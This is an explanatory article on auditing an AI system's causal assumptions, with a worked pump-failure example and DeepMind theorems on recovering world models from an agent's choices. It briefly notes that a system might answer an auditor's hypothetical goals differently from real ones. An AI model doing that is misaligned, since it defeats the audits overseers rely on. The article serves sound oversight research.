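# Auditing an AI system's causal model: whether humans can follow how its causal assumptions change

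## What a causal model is, and the ways a system's can change

Auditing an AI system's causal model means finding out which assumptions about cause and effect the system relies on when it plans or gives advice, and whether those assumptions have changed since the last inspection. A system that recommends maintenance for a factory, or treatment for a patient, has to predict what would happen if someone took its advice. That prediction depends on assumptions about what causes what, even if nobody wrote them down. Further training can change these assumptions, and so can a conversation with a user or evidence the system reads during a task. The people who run the factory would want to know when the assumptions change and whether the new ones are better.

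Causal modelling provides a language for stating such assumptions exactly. A causal model consists of a set of variables, arrows that show which variables directly affect which others, and rules that describe the form of each effect. A causal assumption is a claim about one element of the model: whether a variable exists, whether an arrow is present, how strong the effect is, or when it applies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the field goes back to the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and computer science, econometrics and philosophy have since added to it.

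### Variables, arrows and rules

A variable is anything that can take different values, such as whether a pump is worn or how fast it runs. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second without passing through any other variable in the model. The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X. Each variable also has a rule, or mechanism, which Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write as

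X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

where PA_i stands for the parents of X_i and U_i is a noise term covering every influence that the model omits. They assume that the noise terms are independent of one another; if two of them moved together, some common cause would be missing from the model. A model in this form is a structural causal model. The sign := means assignment, as in a programming language. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) puts weight on that detail, because an ordinary equation can be turned round and an assignment cannot: the parents determine X_i, and X_i does not determine its parents.

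Two of the three kinds of question people can ask of such a model are about observation and intervention. An observational question has the form: given that X has the value x, how probable is Y? An intervention sets X from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, as Schölkopf and colleagues remark, but closing them doesn't affect the weather. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, writes an intervention as do(X = x) and defines it as replacing the model's rule for X with the constant x while leaving every other rule alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas grill. Normally the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. If someone pours in kerosene and lights it with a match, the usual rule for the flame no longer applies, but the flame still determines how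 well the meat cooks. The gas knob stays where it was, because setting an effect doesn't change its causes.

In terms of probabilities, a causal model splits the joint distribution of its variables into one factor for each mechanism:

P(X_1, …, X_n) = P(X_1 | PA_1) × … × P(X_n | PA_n)

The truncated factorisation gives the result of do(X_k = x) by removing the factor for X_k and replacing X_k with x in the remaining factors. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines a graph as causal if this formula gives the right answer for every intervention. The paper also allows soft interventions, which replace a variable's factor with a different one, whereas hard interventions fix the variable's value. For example, a device that makes a pump vibrate less often, without stopping the vibration altogether, is a soft intervention.

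A counterfactual question is about a single case that has already happened, such as whether a patient who died would have lived with the other drug. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) distinguishes such questions from interventional ones, which are about a population and are answered by averaging over all the noise. Answering a counterfactual question instead means using what happened to learn about the noise in that case, holding that noise fixed, and then changing X.

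### One pump, two models

Suppose a factory operator logs whether a pump vibrates (V) and whether it fails (F). Bearing wear (W) also matters, but nobody logs it. The pump is worn in 20% of records. A worn pump vibrates with probability 0.9 and an unworn one with probability 0.1.

In Model A, wear causes both vibration and failure (W→V and W→F), so vibration is a symptom of wear. A worn pump fails with probability 0.5 and an unworn one with probability 0.05. In Model B, wear causes vibration, which breaks the pump (W→V→F). A vibrating pump fails with probability 0.362 and a still one with probability 0.062.

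Out of 1,000 records, Model A predicts 94 in which the pump vibrates and fails (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.094), 166 with vibration only, 46 with failure only, and 694 with neither. Model B predicts the same four counts. Its failure rates are 94/260 with vibration and 46/740 without it, both rounded.

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate overall | 14% | 14% |
| Failure rate among pumps seen vibrating | 36.2% | 36.2% |
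| Failure rate among pumps seen still | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Failure rate after suppressing vibration, do(V = 0) | 14% | 6.2% |
| Failure rate after forcing vibration, do(V = 1) | 14% | 36.2% |

The last two rows come from the truncated factorisation. Under Model A, removing the factor for V leaves P(W) and P(F | W), so the failure rate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14% whatever value V is set to. Under Model B, the remaining factor for failure is P(F | V), so suppressing vibration lowers the rate to 6.2%. A damper is therefore worth buying under Model B if it costs less than 7.8% of the cost of a failure, but it isn't worth buying at any price under Model A.

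Treating a symptom as a cause leads to bad advice even when every logged probability is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case with the same structure and nearly the same numbers. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency (probability 0.2), which makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to get a migraine. Learning that she ate a banana raises the probability of a migraine to about 0.65, but making her eat one leaves it at 0.26. If the banana is worth 1 and the migraine −20, someone who treats the action as evidence skips the banana (expected value −2.4, against −12 for eating it), while someone who treats it as an intervention eats it (−4.2, against −5.2 for skipping it).

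Counterfactual questions require more information than either pump model provides so far. Suppose a pump vibrated and failed, and we want to know whether it would have survived with the vibration suppressed. Under Model A, it would still have failed, because its wear and noise term would have been the same. Under Model B, the probability that it would have survived is between 83% and 100%, and the figures above are not enough to narrow that range. The lower end assumes that every pump that would fail while still would also fail while shaking, so 6.2 of every 36.2 failures would have happened anyway. The upper end assumes that no pump would fail in both conditions. The range exists because different functions f_F can produce the same P(F | V). As Schölkopf and colleagues explain, this is why arrows and probabilities are enough for interventions, while counterfactuals require the functions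 and their noise.

### Why the logs cannot choose

A causal quantity is identifiable if the available data and stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Under Pearl's definition, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and give the same probabilities for the data must also give the same value for the quantity. Models A and B give the same observational probabilities for V and F but different values of P(F | do(V = 0)). The effect of a damper therefore cannot be identified from the logs alone, however many records they contain.

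Different causal graphs can produce the same correlations. Stork numbers and human births are correlated across Europe, and Schölkopf and colleagues list the graphs that would explain this: storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or something like economic development drives both. Measuring a third variable helps only partly. X→Y→Z, its reversal X←Y←Z and the fork X←Y→Z all imply that X and Z are independent once Y is known, so no amount of data on those dependences can distinguish them. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent.

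Additional measurements or assumptions can break the tie. For example, logging wear would help distinguish the models, because worn pumps fail 50% of the time under Model A and 33% under Model B. It would also let the operator compute the effect of a damper without choosing between the models, provided there is no other hidden common cause. The operator would calculate the failure rate of still pumps separately for worn and unworn ones, then average the two with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The result is 14% if Model A is right and 6.2% if Model B is. Knowing the order of events also helps, because it rules out arrows from later events to earlier ones.

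An AI system trained on the operator's original logs could learn either Model A or Model B, and a second round of training could replace one with the other. That change would reverse the system's advice about dampers without affecting its accuracy on held-back records.

### The network's computation and the world it models

A neural network passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs fit the training data. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and they change with the input.

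The phrase "the causal model of a neural network" can therefore mean two things, and people often confuse them. It can mean a model of the network's computation, in which the variables are activations and the arrows run from layer to layer. It can also mean the network's causal model of the world, in which the variables are things like wear and vibration.

Engineers already have the model of the computation, in full. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, concede that in an obvious sense we know every low-level causal fact about a deep learning system, since its vectors, weights and functions account for everything it does. The trouble is that people cannot read understanding off billions of multiplications. Experiments on the computation are easy to run as well. Suppose an engineer overwrites one activation and the system's recommendation flips from "fit a damper"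 to "replace the bearing". The engineer has found an arrow inside the network: this number affects that output. Whether the network's picture of the pump has an arrow from vibration to failure is still open. The experiment bears on that only if the overwritten number stands for something about the pump, such as its vibration, and someone has to show that it does. (Causal abstraction, in the sense of Geiger and colleagues, is a formal test of such a correspondence.)

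A world model, broadly, is whatever in a system lets it predict how its environment will evolve, and it need not be causal in every respect. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give fairly exact criteria for when a network uses one. They imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images of a living room into motor commands. On their account, the network uses a world model if its computation passes through an intermediate state that matches the robot's position on a simplified floor plan and suffices to determine its motion. They add conditions to exclude matches that are trivial by-products of the data or the task. However, they leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network could meet their criteria by tracking where the robot is, whether or not it represents what would happen if someone moved the sofa. An auditor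 who finds a world model is therefore closer to finding a causal model but has not yet found one.

The ambiguity in the pump example also applies to the variables themselves. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that several different sets of hidden variables can fit the same data equally well. It resolves this only by adding further structure, beginning with the finite precision of computers, which lets it treat every variable as a string of bits. An auditor therefore should not assume that a network trained on pump records contains anything that corresponds to "wear". Richens and Everitt proved that sufficiently adaptable agents must have learned an approximate causal model of their surroundings, but the theorem's conditions are demanding.

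### Where a change can happen

Changes to a system's weights last the longest. If training moves a system from Model B to Model A, everyone who uses the new version gets advice based on Model A.

A language model can also change its advice when its context changes, even if its weights stay fixed. The context is the text the model is currently processing, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has opened. Suppose a user mentions that the factory fitted dampers to forty pumps last year and the failure rate did not change. A system that had been recommending dampers may then treat vibration as a symptom rather than a cause of failure for the rest of that conversation. An auditor who compares the weights before and after will find no difference.

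The mechanism behind this is attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each token (a word or piece of a word) influences the processing of later ones. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) point out that the network computes new attention values for each sequence, using the same weights. They interpret those values as a causal graph over the tokens, with a separate structural causal model for each sequence. For example, in a game of Othello, their graph has an arrow from Black's opening move to Black's next move, which was possible only because the opening move had flipped a disc. The interpretation rests on strong assumptions, including linear relations and normally distributed noise, and its variables are moves in a game rather than quantities like wear. But an auditor needs only the uncontroversial part, which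 is that the same weights carry out different computations in different contexts.

The remaining place for causal assumptions is stored notes, which some systems keep in files between sessions. A line such as "vibration causes failures, fit dampers" can shape later advice until someone edits it. Notes that people can read as a graph, program or text form a written causal model. Such a file is easy to read, but reading it doesn't establish whether the system acts on it.

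A system can change its forecast during a conversation without changing its causal model. If a system that holds Model A is told that the pump is worn, its forecast of failure should rise from 14% to 50%. The model's arrows and probabilities stay the same, because the system has only learned a fact about one pump.

### What can change

The smallest change is to the strength of an existing arrow. If a system with Model B lowers P(F | V) from 0.362 to 0.2, it will still predict that a damper reduces failures, but from 9.8% to 6.2% rather than from 14% to 6.2%. Adding or removing an arrow has a larger effect. Changing from Model B to Model A eliminates the predicted benefit entirely, and the change can't be detected from the logged predictions.

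The conditions under which an arrow applies can also change while its strength stays the same. For example, vibration might break the pump only above a certain speed. An auditor who tests only at low speed will miss any revision that concerns high speed. No list of test conditions is complete, because every causal model leaves out some background conditions. The equations for the gas grill don't include oxygen, though there is no flame without it.

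Changes to a model's variables are the hardest to describe. A system might split "vibration" into two kinds, or stop distinguishing wear from age. It might also insert metal fatigue between vibration and failure, so that V→F becomes V→fatigue→F. Comparing the arrows would show that the direct arrow from vibration to failure is gone, but suppressing vibration still has exactly the same effect, because whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes.

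A selection diagram records the differences between two causal models that share a graph. It adds an extra arrow to that graph for every variable whose function or noise distribution differs between the models. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim designed it for questions such as whether the results of a trial in Los Angeles carry over to New York, but two versions of an AI system's causal model would also fit the definition. The diagram shows changes in strength but not new or missing arrows, because both models must have the same graph. If a variable has no extra arrow, the analyst has assumed that its mechanism is the same in both models, and an auditor should not mistake that assumption for a finding.

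A change in the world can shift the data in a way that looks like a change in the causal model. Suppose Model A is true and the proportion of worn pumps doubles to 40%. Only one factor, P(W), has changed, but in the logs the failure rate rises from 36.2% to 43.6% among vibrating pumps and from 6.2% to 8.1% among still ones. Under Model B, vibration would seem to have become more dangerous. Schölkopf and colleagues describe the general pattern in their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis: small changes in a distribution tend to alter only a few factors when the factors follow the true causal graph, and many when they do not. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) uses this hypothesis to choose between candidate graphs. It counts how many of each graph's factors change from one environment to another and prefers the graph with the fewest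 changes. On the pump data, it would prefer Model A, which needs one change, to Model B, which needs two.

The hypothesis gives no reason to expect that retraining a network will change its causal assumptions only a few at a time. It is about mechanisms in the world, which operate separately, whereas a single training update can change every weight in a network at once.

### What an audit of change must deliver

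An audit of change has to establish that something changed, what it was, and how it affects the system's decisions. Showing that a causal assumption differs after training is much harder than showing that the weights differ, which is trivial. Once auditors have identified the changed assumption, they still have to work out whether it matters. The switch from Model B to Model A is decisive for someone thinking of buying dampers. It matters less to someone who can only prevent wear by replacing bearings early, because failures fall to 9.2% under Model B and 5% under Model A, and the replacement may well be worth the money in both cases. Decisions can also change when the causal model does not. For example, a system may stop recommending dampers if their price doubles.

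An auditor may be able to name what changed without recovering both causal models in full. When the variables are measurable, statistical methods can detect altered mechanisms without estimating either graph. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) extends this idea to unobserved variables in linear models. That is closer to an auditor's situation, where "vibration" is at best a pattern spread over thousands of activations.

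A variable's encoding is the pattern of activations that represents it in the network, and retraining can change the encoding while the causal assumption stays the same. Suppose the auditor has a small classifier that detects from the old version's activations whether the pump is vibrating. Retraining changes the encoding, so the classifier returns noise, and the auditor wrongly concludes that vibration is no longer part of the system's causal model. The auditor can also miss a real change, because the classifier may still detect vibration correctly in a network that no longer uses it to predict failure.

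## Recovering the causal model from what the system does

An auditor who studies only a system's choices, not its activations, cannot be misled by a change of encoding. The auditor describes a situation, records which option the system chooses, then alters the situation slightly and records the new choice. This also works when a company keeps its weights private. But one choice reveals very little. A system that advises against a painkiller may have a model in which the drug does nothing, or one in which the patient is not in pain, or it may put a heavy weight on side effects. Two theorems from Google DeepMind describe when a large enough set of choices can determine which explanation is right. Both apply only to systems that perform their tasks well.

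### The point at which a choice flips

Richens and Everitt consider a system that makes a single decision and keeps deciding well when someone intervenes on its environment. They measure how well it decides by its regret, the expected utility it loses by not making the best decision. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for instance by fixing its value or swapping yes and no. A mixture carries out one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. If regret is zero under every mixture of local interventions, the system's choices almost always determine the causal graph and its probabilities, at least for the variables that affect its utility.

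The auditor uses the mixtures to measure the system's causal model. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor decides whether to give a painkiller to a patient who may have either or both of two diseases, X and Y. Treatments can cure the diseases, but nobody can observe them. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, the painkiller is worth 4 to a patient with both diseases, 3 with X only, 2 with Y only and −1 with neither, while withholding it is worth 0. The auditor wants to find p = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)), which is how common Y is, according to the system's model, once doctors have cured X in everyone.

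1. Tell the system that doctors have cured X in every patient, and record its choice. Suppose it withholds the painkiller.
2. Find an intervention under which the other choice is plainly right. Removing X and giving everyone Y will do (on paper, at least), because the painkiller is then worth 2.
3. Mix the two, with probability q for the cure alone and 1 − q for the cure plus Y. Vary q until the system's choice flips.
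4. Solve for p. At the flip both options are worth the same, so q(3p − 1) + 2(1 − q) = 0. A flip at q = 0.83 gives p = 0.2.

The auditor then repeats the exercise for patients who all have X. The painkiller is now always worth giving, so the auditor has to use an intervention that removes both diseases as the comparison. If the choice flips at q = 0.217, the system's model puts Y at 60% among patients with X and 20% among those without it, so X causes Y in the model. If the choice flips at q = 0.238, the model puts Y at 20% in both groups, so X has no effect on Y.

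With more variables, the auditor fixes all but one, so that the free variable responds only to its parents, and then changes the fixed variables one at a time to see which are parents. Unlike the pump logs, good decisions under interventions almost always identify a single graph. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and so never affects which decision is best.

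To use this procedure, the auditor must know the system's utility function, because the equations use the exact value the system places on each outcome. The auditor also needs a complete list of the relevant variables, including their common causes, and has to tell the system which intervention took place. There must be no single option that is best in every possible environment, because then the system's choice would never flip. The decision also must not affect the variables that determine its value. A painkiller that affects neither disease meets this condition, but a robot that moves furniture does not. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to hold without this condition, since they adopted it mainly to simplify the proofs.

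If regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it. In the painkiller example, the two flip points, 0.217 and 0.238, are close together. A system that tolerates losses of 0.09, where an unneeded dose counts as a loss of 1, could flip at 0.217 even though its model has no arrow from X to Y. The procedure therefore includes an arrow only when regret cannot explain the difference, which means it never adds a false arrow but can miss weak ones.

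Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. With a regret bound equal to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure still found the right causal direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. It can therefore tolerate imperfect decisions. But the agents were simulated: the researchers computed the best decision from the true model and let the agent choose at random whenever the worse decision stayed within the bound. The test therefore doesn't show whether any trained network decides well enough, under enough interventions, for the procedure to work.

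### Either-or goals

Most planning systems change their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem for this case. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, where taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The world model to recover is the full table of these probabilities.

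A goal in this setting is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest list. The agent must be competent at goals up to depth n, meaning its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.04, it must succeed at least 48% of the time at a goal that a perfect planner would achieve half the time.

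The auditor sets goals that the agent can satisfy in either of two ways. Suppose a maintenance robot restarts a jammed machine, and each restart clears the jam with probability P. The auditor asks the robot to press a green or a red button and then restart the jammed machine 20 times. The robot meets the goal if it presses green and clears at most k jams, or if it presses red and clears more than k. It cannot influence how many restarts work, so its only decision is which button to press, and pressing green is a bet that no more than k restarts will succeed.

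The auditor raises k from 0 to 20 and watches for the switch from red to green. If P = 0.3, the probability of five or fewer successes is 42% and the probability of six or fewer is 61%, so a perfect planner switches at k = 6. The auditor then estimates P as (6 − ½)/20 = 0.275, and repeats this for every combination of state, action and outcome to fill in the table.

An imperfect agent may switch early or late, because δ lets it take the worse bet when the two are close. From a switch at k*, the auditor can infer only that "k* or more successes" has a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and that the same holds for "k* or fewer". Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then limits how far k* can be from the true average. Each trial uses two sub-goals, one for getting to the jammed machine and restarting it and one for the outcome, so a goal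 of depth n has room for (n − 1)/2 trials. The error in the estimate is therefore at most

sqrt( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For very competent agents and deep goals, Richens and colleagues derive a faster rate, with an error of the order of δ/√n + 1/n.

### Why rare events are hard to audit

The bound gets smaller as P approaches zero, but P itself shrinks faster. These are the values for δ = 0.04, with the error as a percentage of P in brackets:

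| True probability P | Largest error at depth 50 | Largest error at depth 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 (21%) | 0.03 (6%) |
| 0.1 | 0.06 (62%) | 0.02 (19%) |
| 0.01 | 0.02 (205%) | 0.006 (64%) |
| 0.001 | 0.007 (652%) | 0.002 (204%) |

At depth 50, the error on an event with a probability of 1% can be twice that probability. This is because a depth of about 50 allows 24 trials, and a perfect planner will bet on zero successes in 24 trials whenever P is below about 2.8%. A system whose model has a 1 in 10,000 risk of an explosion therefore gives exactly the same answers as one whose model has a 1 in 50 risk. Training could change the risk in the model from the lower figure to the higher one, and the audit would not detect the change.

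Longer goals reduce the error, but only if the system can achieve them. To bring the maximum error on a 1% probability down to half its value, the system would have to be competent at goals with about 830 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with limited competence may never have needed to learn about unlikely transitions, in which case an auditor has nothing to recover about them.

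### The test on 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount, and recovered each agent's table from its choices. With goals up to depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

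Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 in the worst case and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered tables were fairly accurate anyway, because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging for auditors, since no real system will be competent at every goal.

Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 reduced the error for the best-trained agents only from 0.034 to 0.031. The remaining error was probably in what the agents had learned. Ten thousand random steps give an agent roughly 100 tries of each combination of state and action, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries produces an average error of about 0.03. If so, deeper questions would have recovered the agent's mistakes more accurately without bringing the auditor closer to the true probabilities.

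The agents in this experiment built an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The procedure had no access to that model, but the researchers knew it was there. A network that learned its behaviour without an explicit model would be a harder and more relevant test.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is uninformative when n = 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better in that case. They consider a myopic agent, which pursues only goals that its next action either achieves or doesn't. Even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices can't be used to bound any transition probability.

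The agent only needs to know which action is best for each target to choose perfectly. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whether the chance of reaching the target is 1% or 99%, so an auditor cannot rule out either figure from the agent's choices. When the agent chooses one action over another, the auditor can infer that the chosen action is at least as likely to reach the target, but not how likely.

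Like the myopic agent, the system in Richens and Everitt's theorem makes only one decision, but its choices reveal its full causal model because the auditor offers it mixtures with known odds, which serve as a measuring scale. The count k has the same role in the either-or goals. The myopic agent never faces a comparison with a known quantity. A system's advice about immediate next steps can therefore be excellent and still be useless to an auditor as evidence about its model.

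### Agents that choose at random or see only part of the environment

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and that it observes the full state of the environment. Language models usually sample their outputs with some randomness, and few real systems observe everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

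For agents that choose at random, the auditor looks at which option is more likely instead of which one the agent picks. The method needs δ to be below ½, and its guarantee is weaker. With m trials, the error is at most

sqrt( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

For 24 trials and δ = 0.04, this comes to about 0.19 when P = 0.5, nearly twice the figure for an agent without randomness. When P = 0.01, it is about 0.09, nine times P itself. An agent with randomness therefore still needs a world model, but the randomness makes that model harder to recover, especially for rare events.

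Cifuentes also requires a less general agent. The original theorem requires competence at all goals of depth n, whose number grows doubly exponentially with n, although its proof uses only a few of them. The new version requires competence only at goals that offer two alternatives, whose number grows exponentially, and achieves an error of order log(n)/n.

The extension to partial observation matters for causal audits because some common causes are hidden, like the pump's unlogged wear. Richens and colleagues had left open what an agent must learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.

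### The world's dynamics or the system's model

As stated, the 2025 theorem is about the environment. If an agent is competent, its choices reveal the environment's true transition probabilities to within the error bound. This helps people learn about the world from a system that understands it better than they do, but it is poorly suited to auditing, because an auditor most wants to know where the system's assumptions are wrong. A system with a badly wrong assumption will fail at some goals, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

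Richens and colleagues get around this by assuming that the agent does well according to its own model, rather than in the real environment. Specifically, they assume that the agent's plans come within a factor of 1 − δ of the best plan, as judged by that model's predictions. The mathematics stays the same, but the procedure now returns the agent's own model, whether or not that model is correct.

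Recovering the causal model depends heavily on the consistency assumption. It is easy to fit some set of beliefs to behaviour; Richens and colleagues note that a world model and a utility function can fit even an agent that acts purely at random. A system would also violate the assumption if it used one rule of thumb for short jobs and another for long ones, or if it answered an auditor's hypothetical goals differently from real ones. The recovered table would then not describe any model the system has. An auditor can partly check for this by asking about the same probability through different goals and seeing whether the answers agree.

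The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, but it does not show that the agent plans with one. A reconstruction from the policy will also underestimate the knowledge of a well-informed agent that plans badly.

### Arrows that planning does not require

Even a complete table of transition probabilities can fail to show which of two variables affects the other. Suppose a boiler's state consists of its temperature and pressure, which both change within a single time step. The table gives the probability of each combination of temperature and pressure after each action. Richens and colleagues explain that almost any such table is compatible both with temperature affecting pressure and with pressure affecting temperature.

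A planner doesn't need the direction of the causal arrow if it can predict what combination of readings each valve setting tends to produce, because it can then choose the best setting for any goal. The direction matters only when someone intervenes in a way the planner can't, such as by fitting a device that holds the pressure constant. Systems that adapt well to such interventions must have learned the direction, and Richens and Everitt's procedure recovers it.

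Adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more causal knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. An auditor who has tested a system only on new goals should not report any arrows between simultaneous variables. The auditor can still report the effects of the system's own actions, because the table includes them. If the system that manages the pumps could fit a damper, the table would show whether the system predicts fewer failures afterwards.

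### How a system extrapolates

The methods above require a system that makes decisions, but many models only make predictions. For these, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to settle on certain patterns when the data would fit many. The probe examines how a model extrapolates from a small amount of data, rather than using a classifier to read its activations. Vafa and colleagues reason that this extrapolation shows the model's assumptions, much as a physicist and an astrologer would draw different conclusions from the same few observations.

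The auditor begins by postulating a world model, which specifies when two inputs describe the same state. In the board game Othello, for example, two sequences of moves are in the same state if they lead to the same board. The auditor labels every possible board 0 or 1 at random, trains the model further on a few labelled sequences, and records which labels it predicts for other sequences. After many rounds with new random labels, two measures summarise the results:

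- The model respects state if sequences that lead to the same board receive the same prediction.
- It distinguishes state if sequences that lead to different boards tend to receive different predictions.

Both are necessary, because a model that predicts 0 for every input respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between states. For continuous quantities such as position and speed, Vafa and colleagues compare the model with an "oracle" that extrapolates from the true state. They check whether the model's predictions for different inputs are related to each other in the same way as the oracle's.

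Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits of planets around a sun. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen, but the probe found little inductive bias towards Newtonian mechanics. When the researchers trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, its predictions were poor. They then looked for the law behind those predictions using symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The resulting formula was nonsensical and differed from one slice of the data to another. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned piecemeal rules of thumb rather than a single law.

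In Othello, the models' extrapolations followed the set of legal next moves more closely than they followed the board. This makes sense because training rewards the models for predicting legal moves, but it means they tend to treat two different boards alike if both allow the same moves.

Richens and colleagues count any accurate predictor of the next state as a world model, and the orbit transformer nearly meets that standard. An auditor who recovered only its predictions of the next position would have found little wrong. But the transformer lacks a consistent rule relating mass and distance to force, which would still hold under an intervention such as doubling the sun's mass. The result doesn't contradict the DeepMind theorems, which concern agents that are competent at many tasks, because the transformer was competent at only one.

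The probe tests only how a model groups situations into states, so a good score doesn't establish the direction of any causal arrow. A poor score rules out the postulated world model without identifying the right one, and Vafa and colleagues needed a separate analysis to find out what their models had learned instead. There is some evidence that the scores matter in practice, because models with better scores also did better when the researchers trained them on new tasks that depended on the state.

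### Repeating the audit after a change

Suppose an auditor recovers a system's table of probabilities before and after a round of training. If both versions are competent and the environment hasn't changed, both tables must be close to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other. The tables can only differ greatly where competence guarantees little accuracy, as with rare events. To detect a change in the system's own model, the auditor has to assume that each version acts consistently with its model.

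Each table also has a margin of error. At depth 50 with δ = 0.04, each estimate could be off by 0.10, so the estimates before and after a revision could be identical even if a probability changed from 0.5 to 0.35. An auditor can be confident of a revision only when the gap between the two estimates exceeds the sum of their margins.

Training can also invalidate the assumptions behind the measurement. If retraining leaves the painkiller system's causal model unchanged but raises the penalty it assigns to an unneeded dose from 1 to 1.25, the flip moves from q = 0.83 to q = 0.77. An auditor who still uses the old utilities will calculate that p has fallen from 0.2 to 0.13 and report a change in the causal model that didn't happen.

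A control question can catch this error. The auditor mixes two interventions that each set whether the patient has X and whether the patient has Y, one leaving the patient with Y only and the other with neither. The system's assumptions about whether X causes Y don't affect this choice. If the flip moves anyway (here from 0.33 to 0.38), the system's utilities have changed or its decisions have become less careful.

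Because Richens and Everitt's procedure leaves out any arrow that regret might explain, a new version of the system that makes the same causal assumptions but has lower regret will appear to have gained arrows. The auditor should therefore measure regret in both versions and compare only the arrows that the procedure could detect in both.

Repeating the inductive bias probe would show whether the new version groups situations differently. The probe involves further training, so the auditor has to run it on copies. But a version that learns faster from small datasets may score differently even if its assumptions haven't changed.

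### When the environment itself changes

The 2025 theorem requires transition probabilities to stay constant over time. The either-or goals depend on this because they only work if repeated trials are draws from the same distribution. Suppose the machine in the earlier example is wearing in, so that the probability of clearing a jam rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 over the 20 restarts. A robot that anticipates this will switch buttons at about 40% successes. The auditor would record a constant probability of 0.4 and miss the rise.

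The problem gets worse if the robot can choose when to act. The goals set no deadline, so a robot that presses the red button could wait for the machine to improve before starting its 20 restarts. Its choice of button would then reflect its opportunities to wait as well as the probability the auditor meant to measure.

If the machine's behavior changes in a repeating pattern, such as between day and night shifts, the auditor can include the shift in the state and recover separate probabilities for each. Including the date in the same way would make "jammed in March" and "jammed in June" different states with their own fixed probabilities. But the theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other, and nobody can get from June back to March.

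Richens and Everitt's theorem is better suited to change in one respect, because it concerns how a system responds to altered environments. But each alteration must be a known departure from the same starting point. The painkiller audit combines the answers to several questions, so if the diseases become more common between questions, the auditor will build a graph from parts of two different models.

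## Finding causal structure inside the network

A program could predict every next position in a game of noughts and crosses by looking it up in a stored table. By the behavioural methods, this program would count as having a world model. Li and colleagues would disagree, because their definition concerns how a network computes its answers. An auditor who has the weights can examine this computation directly. Most researchers who do so train probes, and most probes decode the values of variables. The arrows between variables are harder to decode, partly because a network usually contains only one example of each arrow.

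### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a network that advises on pumps represents bearing wear. The auditor runs the network on several thousand records of pumps that engineers have opened and inspected, and saves the activations at one layer, perhaps 500 numbers per record. The probe multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability that the bearing is worn. Training adjusts only these coefficients. The auditor then measures the probe's accuracy on records not used in training.

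High accuracy means that a simple formula can recover wear from the activations, but accuracy needs a baseline. If 80% of the pumps are unworn, a probe that always predicts "unworn" scores 80%. A probe with many coefficients may also fit chance patterns in the sample. To check for this, the auditor trains a second probe on the same activations with the labels shuffled at random. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy is little evidence that the activations contain information about wear.

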